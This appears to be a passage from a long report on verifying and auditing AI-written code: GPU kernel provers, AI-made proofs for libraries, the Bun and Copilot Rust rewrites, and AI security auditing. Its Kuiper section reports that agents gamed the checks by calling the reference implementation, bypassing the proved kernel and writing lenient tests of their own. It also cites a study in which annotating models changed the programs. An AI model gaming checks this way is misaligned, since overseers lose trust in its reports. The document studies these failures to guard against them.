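The claim that verification now keeps pace with generation holds for a few finished kernels, but the proofs use a lot of tokens. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each single operation it proved in PTX, and Opus 5.5 read 107 million for each fused operation. A search that tries hundreds of candidates could hardly do this for all of them, so it makes more sense to prove only the winner.

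For the production result, the team rewrote every kernel into a form that LARK accepts, and in nine of the ten cases the rewriting changed what the kernel does. Most changes were minor, such as using 32-bit instead of 64-bit indices. But one kernel from vLLM is meant to multiply by weights compressed to 4 bits, and the version that LARK proved has no decompression step. LARK also rejects kernels that use bf16, 8-bit numbers, atomic operations or asynchronous copies, so it still cannot verify many of the fastest kernels for recent chips.

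### The data race in llm.c

The tenth production kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a project for training language models in plain C and CUDA. It goes through each row three times, first to find the maximum, then to add up the exponentials, and finally to write the results. In the example that LARK found, a row has 50,257 entries.

During the third pass, some threads reach positions beyond the end of the row. The code makes them read the last entry instead, so they don't read outside the array. Thread 0 can therefore read entry 50,256 (the last, counting from zero) while thread 80 writes it, with no barrier between the read and the write.

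Thread 0 then discards the value, so the race did not change the output on the tested shapes, and no test that compares outputs could have found it. LARK's condition prohibits every race, even harmless ones, and GLM 5.3 found the two threads involved after ten attempts at a proof. Reading the entry only when the position is inside the row removes the race without changing any result, and Opus 5.5 proved the repaired kernel correct.

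The researchers call this a bug in their summary, which is fair if a kernel has to be race-free, but the word could wrongly suggest that llm.c computed wrong answers. Rejecting even harmless races still seems sensible here, because the fix is one line and showing that a race is harmless takes careful reading.

### Proving equivalence with algebra

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, a tool that checks whether two GPU kernels are equivalent without using AI-written proofs. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. It then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

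For a row of two numbers, the plain softmax kernel gives this formula for the first output:

*e*^*x*₀ / (*e*^*x*₀ + *e*^*x*₁)

The fast version subtracts the maximum *M* first:

*e*^(*x*₀ − *M*) / (*e*^(*x*₀ − *M*) + *e*^(*x*₁ − *M*))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by *e*^*M* gives the first, so the two are equal.

Volta decides such questions automatically by rewriting the difference between two outputs as a sum of terms *p* × *e*^*h*, where *p* and *h* are polynomials. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if all the exponents *h* differ, the sum is zero everywhere only when every *p* is zero. With one variable, this is because one exponential eventually outgrows all the others, so they can't cancel it and its polynomial must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. Volta can therefore settle the question by comparing coefficients.

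Checking a kernel took less than three minutes. Volta also detects races, and it rejected three handwritten kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Like some of the AI-written kernels with races, these relied on the 32 threads of a group running in step.

The tool also exposed a memory error while the researchers were verifying an AI-generated convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. In their example, 64 threads read from a shared-memory array with 48 entries, so the last 16 threads read past the end and then discard the result. The three generations of NVIDIA chips they tried returned zeros without crashing, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer can miss such reads. The output is correct today, but nothing guarantees that the code will work on future chips.

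Volta requires all sizes to be known in advance and doesn't support square roots, which rules out RMSNorm. It also compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way, so a kernel that is wrong only in the second block would pass.

### Proving only that a kernel is safe

Memory safety and freedom from races are easier to prove than equivalence, because the proof doesn't have to describe what the kernel computes. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025), an AI agent adds annotations to CUDA code, which VerCors then checks. The annotations divide up one unit of permission for each memory cell. A thread needs the whole unit to write to the cell, but any fraction is enough to read it. The fractions never add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to a cell while another is using it.

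ProofWright proved that 74% of the kernels it tried on KernelBench's single-operation tasks were memory-safe and free of data races, taking about three minutes for each, but it proved equivalence for only 14% of the tasks. The equivalence proof also relies on an AI model to translate the kernel into the proof language. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) object in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* that a faulty translation would produce a proof about a different program.

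ProofWright's leading example of a hidden bug is less alarming than it sounds. A sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 processes numbers in groups of four, and the first thread of each block handles any left over. ProofWright reports that threads from several blocks can write the same leftover entry. But in the published code, a second block reaches those entries only if blocks have one or two threads, far fewer than normal, and even then both threads would write the same value.

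*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) extends this approach to more complex kernels but does not check equivalence. In tests on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, the system proved 11.4% of the programs safe, reported potential bugs in 78.6% and was inconclusive on the rest.

The 78.6% isn't a defect rate, because whether a kernel is defective depends on what callers can pass to it. In one example, a kernel reads eight bias values at a time. If the bias has only one value, it also reads seven values that belong to something else. This flaw is harmless in a program that always supplies a long enough bias, but serious if an untrusted caller can choose the length.

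Another bug, in a kernel used in training, is easier to trigger. The kernel copies entries out of a cache and then clears them. If the same cache position appears twice, one block can clear the entry before another has read it, so the other block reads zeros and the gradient is wrong. Every access is within the array's bounds, and Compute Sanitizer doesn't report the race.

In KernelArmor, an agent optimised kernels using the verifier's feedback. All 77 runs ended with a kernel that was proved memory-safe and race-free, and together these kernels kept 99% of the speedup achieved without verification.

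### Writing the proof together with the code

Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language that requires safety proofs in the source code and generates CUDA from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced proved kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single operations, with a person guiding the design and reviewing the results. Most of these kernels are slower than hand-tuned code.

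The agents looked for shortcuts despite the proofs. Early on, they repeatedly submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference, or connecting code that bypassed the proved kernel. They also wrote their own test programs with convenient tolerances. The researchers had to write rules against these tricks and check for them, because a proof about a kernel doesn't apply to a program that never runs it.

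### Exact numbers and rounded ones

LARK and Volta prove equality over exact real numbers. The order in which a kernel adds numbers makes no difference over the reals, so a proof doesn't need to account for it. But two formulas that are equal over the reals can behave very differently on a chip.

In Volta's softmax example, the plain version and the version that subtracts the maximum are equal as formulas, so Volta accepts either as a replacement for the other. But the plain version overflows in fp32 if a row contains 100, and returns NaN for that entry. An optimiser could therefore remove the subtraction and still get an equivalence proof. Zhang and colleagues say that LARK does not verify rounding or overflow behaviour, which they leave to tests on a GPU.

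Kuiper proves exact floating-point equality only for simple operations such as ReLU. The paper reports 14 of these in its text but marks 22 in its table. For the rest, Kuiper proves that the output approximates the right real number, but not how large the error can be. For example, KernelBench rejected the textbook matrix multiplication, but a version that compensates for rounding when it adds the numbers came within about 0.03 of PyTorch's result. Both versions meet the same specification, so the proof can't be used to distinguish them.

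Browne and colleagues work with fp32 arithmetic directly. Their system translates the PyTorch program and the CUDA kernel into Lean and proves that the outputs match exactly, then uses VerCors to check for races and memory errors. With Claude Opus 5, all 30 kernels passed the Lean part, 23 passed the safety part and 22 passed both. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 11 passed both. Some safe kernels failed the safety part because they lacked annotations.

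This method catches differences that proofs over the real numbers can't represent. Floating-point arithmetic has both +0 and −0. One of Opus 5's kernels replaced negative numbers with +0 but let −0 through, because −0 doesn't count as less than 0. The reference turns −0 into +0. Few users would notice the difference, although 1 divided by −0 is minus infinity. A softmax kernel by GPT-5.6 Terra had a more serious mismatch. It used a maximum function that ignores NaNs, while the reference passes them on.

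Requiring exact equality rules out many of the optimizations that make kernels fast. A matrix multiplication proved this way has to add its products in the order the specification gives, so it can't split a sum among threads in the usual way. The researchers weren't trying to write fast kernels, and their results don't show that the method would work on fast ones. They also assume that the reference and the kernel use the same exponential function, and that the solver and the translation from CUDA are correct.

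What users would ideally have is a proof that a fast kernel's rounding error stays below a stated limit. Such limits exist but are often too loose. If *u* is the largest relative rounding error of a format, the error in a sum of *n* numbers, added in any order, is at most roughly

(*n* − 1) × *u* × (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

When 4,096 positive numbers are added in fp32, the worst-case bound on rounding error is about 0.025% of the sum, which is good enough for most purposes. In bf16, the bound is 16 times the sum, which is useless because typical errors are far smaller. Driscoll and colleagues left such bounds out of Volta because contrived inputs make them huge.

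| System | What it proves | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARK | Same function, no races | Exact | 10 of 12 single operations in PTX, 5 of 5 fused ones |
| Volta | Same function, no races | Exact | Every race-free kernel tested, first block only |
| ProofWright | Memory and race safety, sometimes same function | Exact | Safety for 74%, same function for 14% |
| KernelArmor | Memory and race safety | Not covered | 11.4% of 740 programs |
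| Kuiper | Memory and race safety, same function | Mostly exact | All 100 single operations, with a few steps unproved |
| Browne and colleagues | Memory and race safety, same output | fp32 | 22 of 30 kernels |

The success rates are weak evidence of which system is best, because each team chose different kernels. KernelArmor has the lowest rate partly because its kernels included some of the most complicated code.

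### What a proof can miss

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found missing conditions, oversimplified problems and theorems that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. For example, a theorem about lists that are both shorter than 128 and longer than 256 holds for every kernel, because no such list exists. LARK guards against this with a proof that some inputs meet its conditions.

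They also cite a study in which models that were supposed to annotate a program changed the program instead. KernelArmor prevents this by deleting the annotations and checking that the remaining code is identical to the original. Martínez and Sorensen say their agents rarely wrote weak specifications when the instructions were clear, but they don't give a rate, and a person reviewed every kernel. Reviewing specifications is easier than reviewing code because specifications are short and many kernels can share them.

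In LARK, fixed code builds the theorem from the task, and agents cannot change it. But AI agents helped write the Lean description of the PyTorch reference, and no proof covers that description. The researchers compare it with PyTorch on random inputs, so part of the guarantee still depends on testing. The description is much simpler than a fast kernel, though, and can be reused for many kernels.

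A specification can also accurately describe a flawed task. For the three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero, code that takes the shortcut of returning zeros could be proved correct.

A proof can leave out a property because nobody included it in the theorem. LARK's model treats memory as unlimited, so a kernel that also wrote a few numbers past the end of its output could still get a certificate. On a real GPU, those numbers might overwrite another program's data. Anyone who relies on LARK therefore needs a separate check, with a tool such as VerCors, that writes stay in bounds.

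Equivalence proofs also don't cover speed, so they wouldn't have flagged most of the kernels in Gallego's experiment that were tuned to the measured settings.

Timing leaks need a specification of their own, because an equivalence proof would accept the token check that stops at the first wrong byte. A suitable specification compares two runs with different secrets. For every guess *g* and any two secrets *s* and *s*′, it requires that

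trace(*g*, *s*) = trace(*g*, *s*′)

where the trace lists the branches the program takes and the memory addresses it uses. The check that stops early fails, because the number of bytes it reads depends on the secret. Reading all 16 bytes passes. Even this proof assumes that the time each instruction takes doesn't depend on the numbers it handles. Somebody also has to realise that timing matters, which is a job for a security review.

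### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the main reason almost nobody proved ordinary software correct was the labor required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about half a working day per line of C.

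Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that all of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software using small programs that pass huge numbers of generated inputs, as arbitrary bytes, to a library and check for crashes.

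EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned these tests into theorems, proving that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

The proofs also uncovered bugs, because a proof that a program never crashes can't succeed if some input crashes it. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

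The 180 million lines of proof are about 900 times as many as for seL4, but most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways, while the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would never crash, and neither would a calculator that ran an attacker's commands and then exited normally. An exception is the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel, which Claude proved follows the published standard for the format, according to OpenNET.

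The proofs have other limits. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and they apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler. But most computers and phones use other processors, and compiling the same library for them produces different machine code, which the proofs don't directly cover.

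Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a breakthrough. The proofs themselves are easy to believe because the checker's result doesn't depend on that interest. Outsiders have more reason to examine the choice of properties and the model of the processor. The drop in cost appears real, and ruling out memory errors removes one of the most dangerous kinds of vulnerability in C code. These gains don't automatically carry over to GPU kernels, because the programs Claude verified run on a single thread, and a proof about a kernel has to account for thousands of threads.

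## What does a security audit add, and who can carry it out?

A security audit looks for ways to misuse code, including ones that nobody thought to cover with a test or a proof. AI models can now do much of the searching, and in 2026 they found serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. People still have to confirm the flaws and release fixes, which takes much longer than finding them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine cited figures of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

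An audit usually follows this order:

1. State what needs protection and from whom.
2. Trace the data an attacker can control.
3. Scan the code without running it.
4. Run the code on huge numbers of generated inputs, with memory and race checkers switched on.
5. Read the riskiest parts by hand.
6. Confirm each finding, and later its fix.

### What an attacker can reach

A security audit starts with a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting and who might attack it. For example, a service that runs a language model for many customers has to protect their prompts, the model's weights and its own uptime. The most likely attacker is a customer who can send any request but can't change the code, so an out-of-bounds read in a kernel is far more serious if that customer can trigger it. A threat model can't cover an attack that nobody imagines, and it goes out of date when circumstances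 change, such as when a company opens an internal tool to the public.

The auditor then traces each value in a request to the code that checks it. A prompt's length might pass through a web server, a scheduler and PyTorch before a kernel uses it as an index. If the developers of each layer assume that another layer checks the length, a bad value can reach the kernel.

*Issues found*, a public list by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a flaw of this kind in vLLM. The program's front end, written in Rust, accepted an empty value in requests for structured output (output in a fixed format). One such request could kill the process that runs the model, even though the flaw involved no reported memory error.

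Tracing has to include code from other projects. In an AI-assisted audit of Rust packages (Openwall, 2026), several flawed packages sat two or three layers of dependencies below a larger application. The application's developers might not know that they use such a package, let alone that a stranger's file can reach it.

### Scanners, fuzzers and sanitizers

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can cover paths that tests rarely take, such as the handling of a failed network connection, but it finds only patterns covered by its rules. A scanner can detect text from a user that ends up in a database command, but it can't easily detect that a page should be visible only to administrators, because the code doesn't specify who ought to see it. Detection rates can be low even for memory errors, and the six scanners in *Broken by Default* missed most of the code that a solver had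 rated as vulnerable.

When most code is fine, false alarms can take up most of the review time. Li and colleagues' kernel audit caught 96% of defective kernels but also failed 37% of clean ones. If a security scanner with the same error rates checked 1,000 programs, 100 of them defective, it would flag 96 defective programs and 333 clean ones, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. At half an hour per warning, checking them all would take about 215 hours, including 167 spent on false alarms.

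Fuzzing runs the program on generated inputs. The best fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it. If a program reads only files that start with four particular bytes, a random input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing this check. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches more code, so the fuzzer can find them separately. With 256 possible values per byte, that takes about 1,000 tries, provided each try changes the right byte.

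A fuzzer also needs a sign that something went wrong. Reading one byte past the end of an array rarely crashes a program, so auditors switch on sanitizers. AddressSanitizer surrounds each array with forbidden memory and stops any program that touches it. Other sanitizers detect races, and NVIDIA's found them in all 220 of the kernels with synchronisation errors. Sanitizers slow programs considerably, so developers usually leave them out of released versions.

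According to its documentation, Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects undefined behaviour, can't prove that code is sound. Code is sound if no safe code that calls it can cause undefined behaviour. One run with undefined behaviour proves that the code is unsound, but any number of clean runs may only mean that the tests missed the case that triggers it. Fuzzers and sanitizers also do little to catch programs that do harm without crashing, like the calculator that runs an attacker's command and then exits normally.

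### Reading the code and confirming the findings

Manual review can catch flaws that depend on what the code is for. It is slow, so auditors concentrate on places where a mistake would do the most damage, such as login checks, code that reads files from untrusted sources and, in Rust, unsafe blocks.

Reading only the unsafe blocks isn't enough, because they rely on the code around them. In November 2026, Bae reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers had used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. In some cases, ordinary safe code could trigger undefined behaviour. Bae traces the bugs to unwarranted assumptions in unsafe code. For example, an unsafe block might skip a bounds check because another function is supposed to return the right length. If a caller can supply that function, a wrong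 length leads directly to a memory error.

The best way to confirm a finding is with a proof of concept, meaning an input or small program that triggers the flaw. In the audit that Openwall published, the auditors discarded or downgraded candidates that lacked one before contacting maintainers. This spares maintainers many false alarms, but it can also lead auditors to dismiss or underrate real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as a race that depends on rare timing.

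After a repair, the auditor runs the proof of concept again, checks that the change hasn't introduced another flaw, and searches for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

### The Bun rewrite

AI can now write code much faster than people can read it. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, into Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of the model working at the same time.

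The change added about a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it all. To finish within those 11 days, 57 people would have had to read for eight hours a day.

Sumner relied mainly on AI reviewers and tests. Two copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors or warnings, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

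Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. On Linux they made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests.

An outside developer, michaellady (2026), objects in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* that the team adjusted some tests in the last two days. At least one adjustment looks reasonable. The test expected an error on text nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version needed less memory per level and could read the text.

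The same analysis found no approving human review on the merge. Sumner did read much of the code alongside the Zig original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences. This is human oversight, but closer to checking samples than to reviewing the whole change.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The mistakes were ordinary, as four of them show.

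| In Zig | In the Rust port | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A check runs the code inside it in every build | Release builds drop the check and the code inside it | Live updates failed in some React projects |
| A text function ignores an odd last byte | The new function stops the program | Some UTF-16 text crashed Bun |
| Room for 8.4 million long file names | A placeholder left room for 270,272 | Some real projects crashed |
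| Colour codes take effect before names go in | Colour codes take effect afterwards | A stray letter followed some package names |

The second mistake could have become a security problem. If a server had used that function on uploaded text, a stranger could have crashed the server with one malformed file.

The third shows the value of a bounds check. The Zig code contained an error that would have written just past the end of an array, and the port's smaller limit made it reachable. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux left out bounds checks for speed. The Rust version kept them, so the program stopped instead of corrupting memory. In Sumner's benchmarks, the Rust version was still 2% to 5% faster, partly because of a compiler technique that optimises across languages.

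### What later security reviews found

The tests and reviews before the merge missed many security issues. kt3k's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists fixes for 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. Some of these issues may have come from the Zig version, which the port copied closely. By July, Bun had been through 11 rounds of AI security review, and a fuzzer had run its parsers 100 billion times. The fuzzing led to about 15 pull requests, which are code changes proposed for review.

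Some of the automatic repairs were faulty too. According to michaellady, the team dropped three of them. One introduced a use-after-free bug, another kept a reference to data that might no longer exist, and the third added checks that didn't fix the vulnerability.

The port also contained a lot of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. In July there were still about 13,000 unsafe blocks, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Of these blocks, 78% were a single line long, typically a call into a C library.

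The small share of unsafe lines understates the risk, because the audit also found functions that Rust treats as safe but that can cause undefined behaviour. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, describes one that stored the address of a piece of text but discarded the compiler's record of how long that text would exist, so safe code could read freed memory. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which makes its callers responsible for the danger but doesn't remove it.

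The rewrite is best compared with the old Bun, which had its own memory errors. Sumner lists several use-after-free bugs that the team fixed in the last Zig release, and says the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs that were still in that version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, has confirmed part of this with a script that exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. The rewrite may well have made Bun safer overall, even though it wasn't ready for release on the day it passed its tests and the team waited until August to release it.

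Comparing old and new code can't reveal some security flaws, such as one that Bun later fixed. When a program fetches a page over an encrypted connection, it has to check that the server's certificate matches the address. Bun instead checked it against the request's Host header if the program had set one, and many proxies copy that header from their users. Someone who could intercept the connection might therefore put their own domain in the header and present a valid certificate for it.

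Sumner calls this "an insecure default" in the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). Bun aims to be compatible with Node.js, and the behaviour matched a Node.js module, so a test that compared Bun with that module would not have caught the flaw. Finding it required asking who controls the header.

### GitHub's rewrite and the limits of human review

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It divided the rewrite into smaller pieces, using 128 pull requests with automated tests and human review. A bridge between the two languages let old and new parts work together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions during the rewrite.

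The result has more than 800,000 lines. If each line was added only once, the average pull request had about 6,250 lines, which would take 31 hours to read carefully. Seven people reading full time could have kept up. That is expensive but possible. When something breaks, it is also easier to find the cause in one of 128 changes than in a single change of a million lines.

Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but Jovanović (2026) questions that account in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. A team supported the engineer, so the AI bill leaves out much of the cost of checking the code.

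GitHub's move to Rust also had fewer memory errors to remove than Bun's, because TypeScript already prevents most of them. The move could even introduce some where unsafe code connects the two languages.

Other evidence shows that people do turn down a lot of AI-written code. Microsoft reports that an AI agent opened 878 pull requests over ten months in the .NET runtime, a codebase of millions of lines that includes a compiler and a garbage collector. The maintainers merged 535 of them, or 61%. A pull request can fail for reasons other than a bug, and the merge rate doesn't measure how many flaws remained in the merged code.

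A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a review has worked. Someone who sees a million passed checks and two AI approvals could easily become overconfident, like the people with AI assistants in Perry and colleagues' study.

### Can a model review its own code?

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of all flaws, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

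*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, the share that gets past both depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only 4% of flaws get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% do. If both always miss the same flaws, ρ is 1 and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two copies of one model learned from the same data, so there is good reason to expect a high correlation.

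In the Bun rewrite, the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and they caught real errors. This is evidence that a model can usefully review its own work. A fresh start probably helps, because the reviewer hasn't read the author's argument that the code is fine. But many of the regressions involved lines that look equivalent in Zig and Rust, and an author and a reviewer could easily both make that kind of mistake. A human reviewer might have missed these regressions too.

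Examining a different kind of evidence may help as much as using a different model. Rust's compiler assumes that while a function has exclusive access to an object, nothing else changes that object, so it can reuse an old copy of a value instead of reading it again. In Bun, some functions called code that could change or free the object, and then used the old value. The source code can look correct even with this bug.

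According to michaellady, a search during the port found 277 suspicious places and narrowed them to 73. Reading the compiled machine code then confirmed that the compiler had produced wrong instructions in 23 of them. One of the 23 reportedly remained unfixed after the merge. By Sumner's account, two AI reviewers had read every line before it entered the project, so their review evidently wasn't enough to prevent these errors. The numbers from michaellady deserve some caution, because the analysis is AI-assisted and its author has already had to correct one major claim.

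Using models from different companies widens the search for problems, but it also adds false alarms, as the two AI judges of KernelBench-Verified's kernels showed when they disagreed.

Comparing two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer found 60% of all flaws too, the total is about 40, because 24 is 60% of 40. Together the two found 36, so they missed about four.

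The estimate assumes that reviewers find flaws independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimated total too low, and any flaw that neither can recognise is left out. A better test would be to plant known flaws in code written by several models and have each model review all of it. If a model misses more flaws in its own code than the other models miss in that code, it has the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing.

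### What AI auditors have found

AI auditing has already improved the security of important software. The programming language PHP is used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits using OpenAI and Google models, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

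TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word of the flaws got out early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

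The largest search covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 23,019 issues in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that more than 90% were real.

This is an impressive result, given how many of the warnings in *Decalage* had nothing to do with the generated code. But a finding can be real without being serious. The Next Web reports that 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical. If all of these come from the 1,752, the model's severity rating was confirmed in about 62% of cases. The 90% also covers only the findings that people checked, which may not be typical of the rest.

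### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

People had checked only 28% of those serious findings by then. The Next Web reports that maintainers had patched just 97 flaws. For each one, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break other people's programs, test it on every supported version and release it. Users then have to install it. Many open-source maintainers do this work in their spare time.

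About 4% of the flaws in the two groups had been marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's November figures. The other 96% aren't necessarily still open to attack, because some reports were recent and a maintainer may repair a flaw without the ledger recording it.

The count comes from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. In its review, the company found many discrepancies in Anthropic's published data, which covered only a small fraction of the findings after five months, but it also called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for discovering flaws. In an earlier review, VulnCheck warned that 168 findings would reach the 90-day disclosure deadline within a month. Researchers usually keep a flaw private for about 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it. Publishing it afterwards pressures slow maintainers but also shows attackers where to look.

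Companies with paid security teams seem to cope better. Anthropic reports that a recent Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The Next Web reports that Oracle also moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Both companies were Anthropic's partners in the project, so they are probably not typical.

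AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, which should relieve some of the pressure. But a wrong repair can be worse than a delay, because people stop looking for a flaw they believe is fixed. The third repair that Bun's team dropped would have had this effect, because it added a check without closing the hole.

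## Which checks should fast generated code pass before deployment?

Before deploying a fast AI-written kernel, a team should decide exactly what the kernel has to do, then run quick automatic checks. Only kernels that pass should go on to proofs, a security audit and live traffic. How many of these steps are worth the money depends on how much damage a failure would do. AI-written code is currently subject to mostly the same rules as any other code, although Linux developers have added rules on disclosure and responsibility.

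Suppose an AI model has written a softmax kernel for a server that runs a language model for many customers. The language model gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the server uses them to pick the next token at random. Each request in a batch has its own row of 50,257 scores.

| Step | What stops the release |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the contract | Nobody can say what the right output is for an input the server might send |
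| 2. Time it against a realistic baseline | The speedup disappears, or is too small to matter |
| 3. Test held-out shapes and values against an fp64 reference | An error above the contract's limit |
| 4. Repeat the same runs | Different outputs, or an earlier output that changes |
| 5. Run memory and race checkers | Any confirmed report about the kernel |
| 6. Prove what current tools can prove | A counterexample |
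| 7. Audit the path from untrusted input | A harmful value that can reach the kernel unchecked |
| 8. Test the whole server | A crash, worse answers or no overall speedup |
| 9. Release in stages | Any wrong output or slowdown on live traffic |

A repaired kernel should go through every step from the second onward again.

### The contract

A contract is a written list of what the kernel's users can rely on. For this kernel, the list might include correct results for 1 to 256 rows of 50,257 scores, with bf16 inputs and fp32 outputs. The server sends any other shape to the old kernel.

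The contract also has to cover bad inputs. The server sets a disallowed token's score to minus infinity. If a faulty filter blocks every token, softmax subtracts minus infinity from itself and gets NaN. The contract could require the kernel to return that NaN so that the server can detect the problem and end the request. Because the rows belong to different customers, the contract should also prohibit a NaN in one row from changing any other row.

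Even a familiar operation needs this much detail. In the audit by Shah and Shrestha, 47.4% of the accepted softmax kernels failed at least one check. Some of those failures would never matter on this server, and the team can use the contract to identify the ones that would.

Real traffic is a good guide to the shapes a contract should cover. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million calls while running real models and merged them into 87,700 distinct cases. They then tested up to five cases for each operation, including the smallest, median and largest. This works well for timing, but to check correctness the team should also test awkward sizes that the contract allows and traffic rarely produces, such as 255 rows.

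### Is the speedup worth having?

Agarwal and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch timings, two of which used compiled code. For table lookups, compiled PyTorch was already four times as fast as the ordinary version, so the choice of baseline can matter a great deal.

They also timed the code that had appeared faster again in a separate process, and could not reproduce three of the claimed speedups. Timing code can also hide a real speedup. One timing loop they had written themselves let the chip slow down between runs, so they mistakenly withdrew a speedup that was real. An established timing function is safer.

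Even a real speedup may save little, because the kernel does only part of the server's work. If softmax takes 2% of the server's time and the new kernel is twice as fast, the saving is 1%. A company that spends $10 million a year on this server would save about $100,000 a year, but a small company would save very little.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of a program's running time that generated kernels could plausibly improve. For language models it was only 8.9% to 16.8%, because most of the time goes to matrix multiplication and attention, which experts have already tuned. They estimated a realistic overall gain of 1.3% to 2.5%. For a recommendation system in use, the share was 58.2% and the estimated gain was 8.6%. A team should make this calculation before generating any kernels, because the result may show that the project isn't worth starting.

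### Testing the outputs

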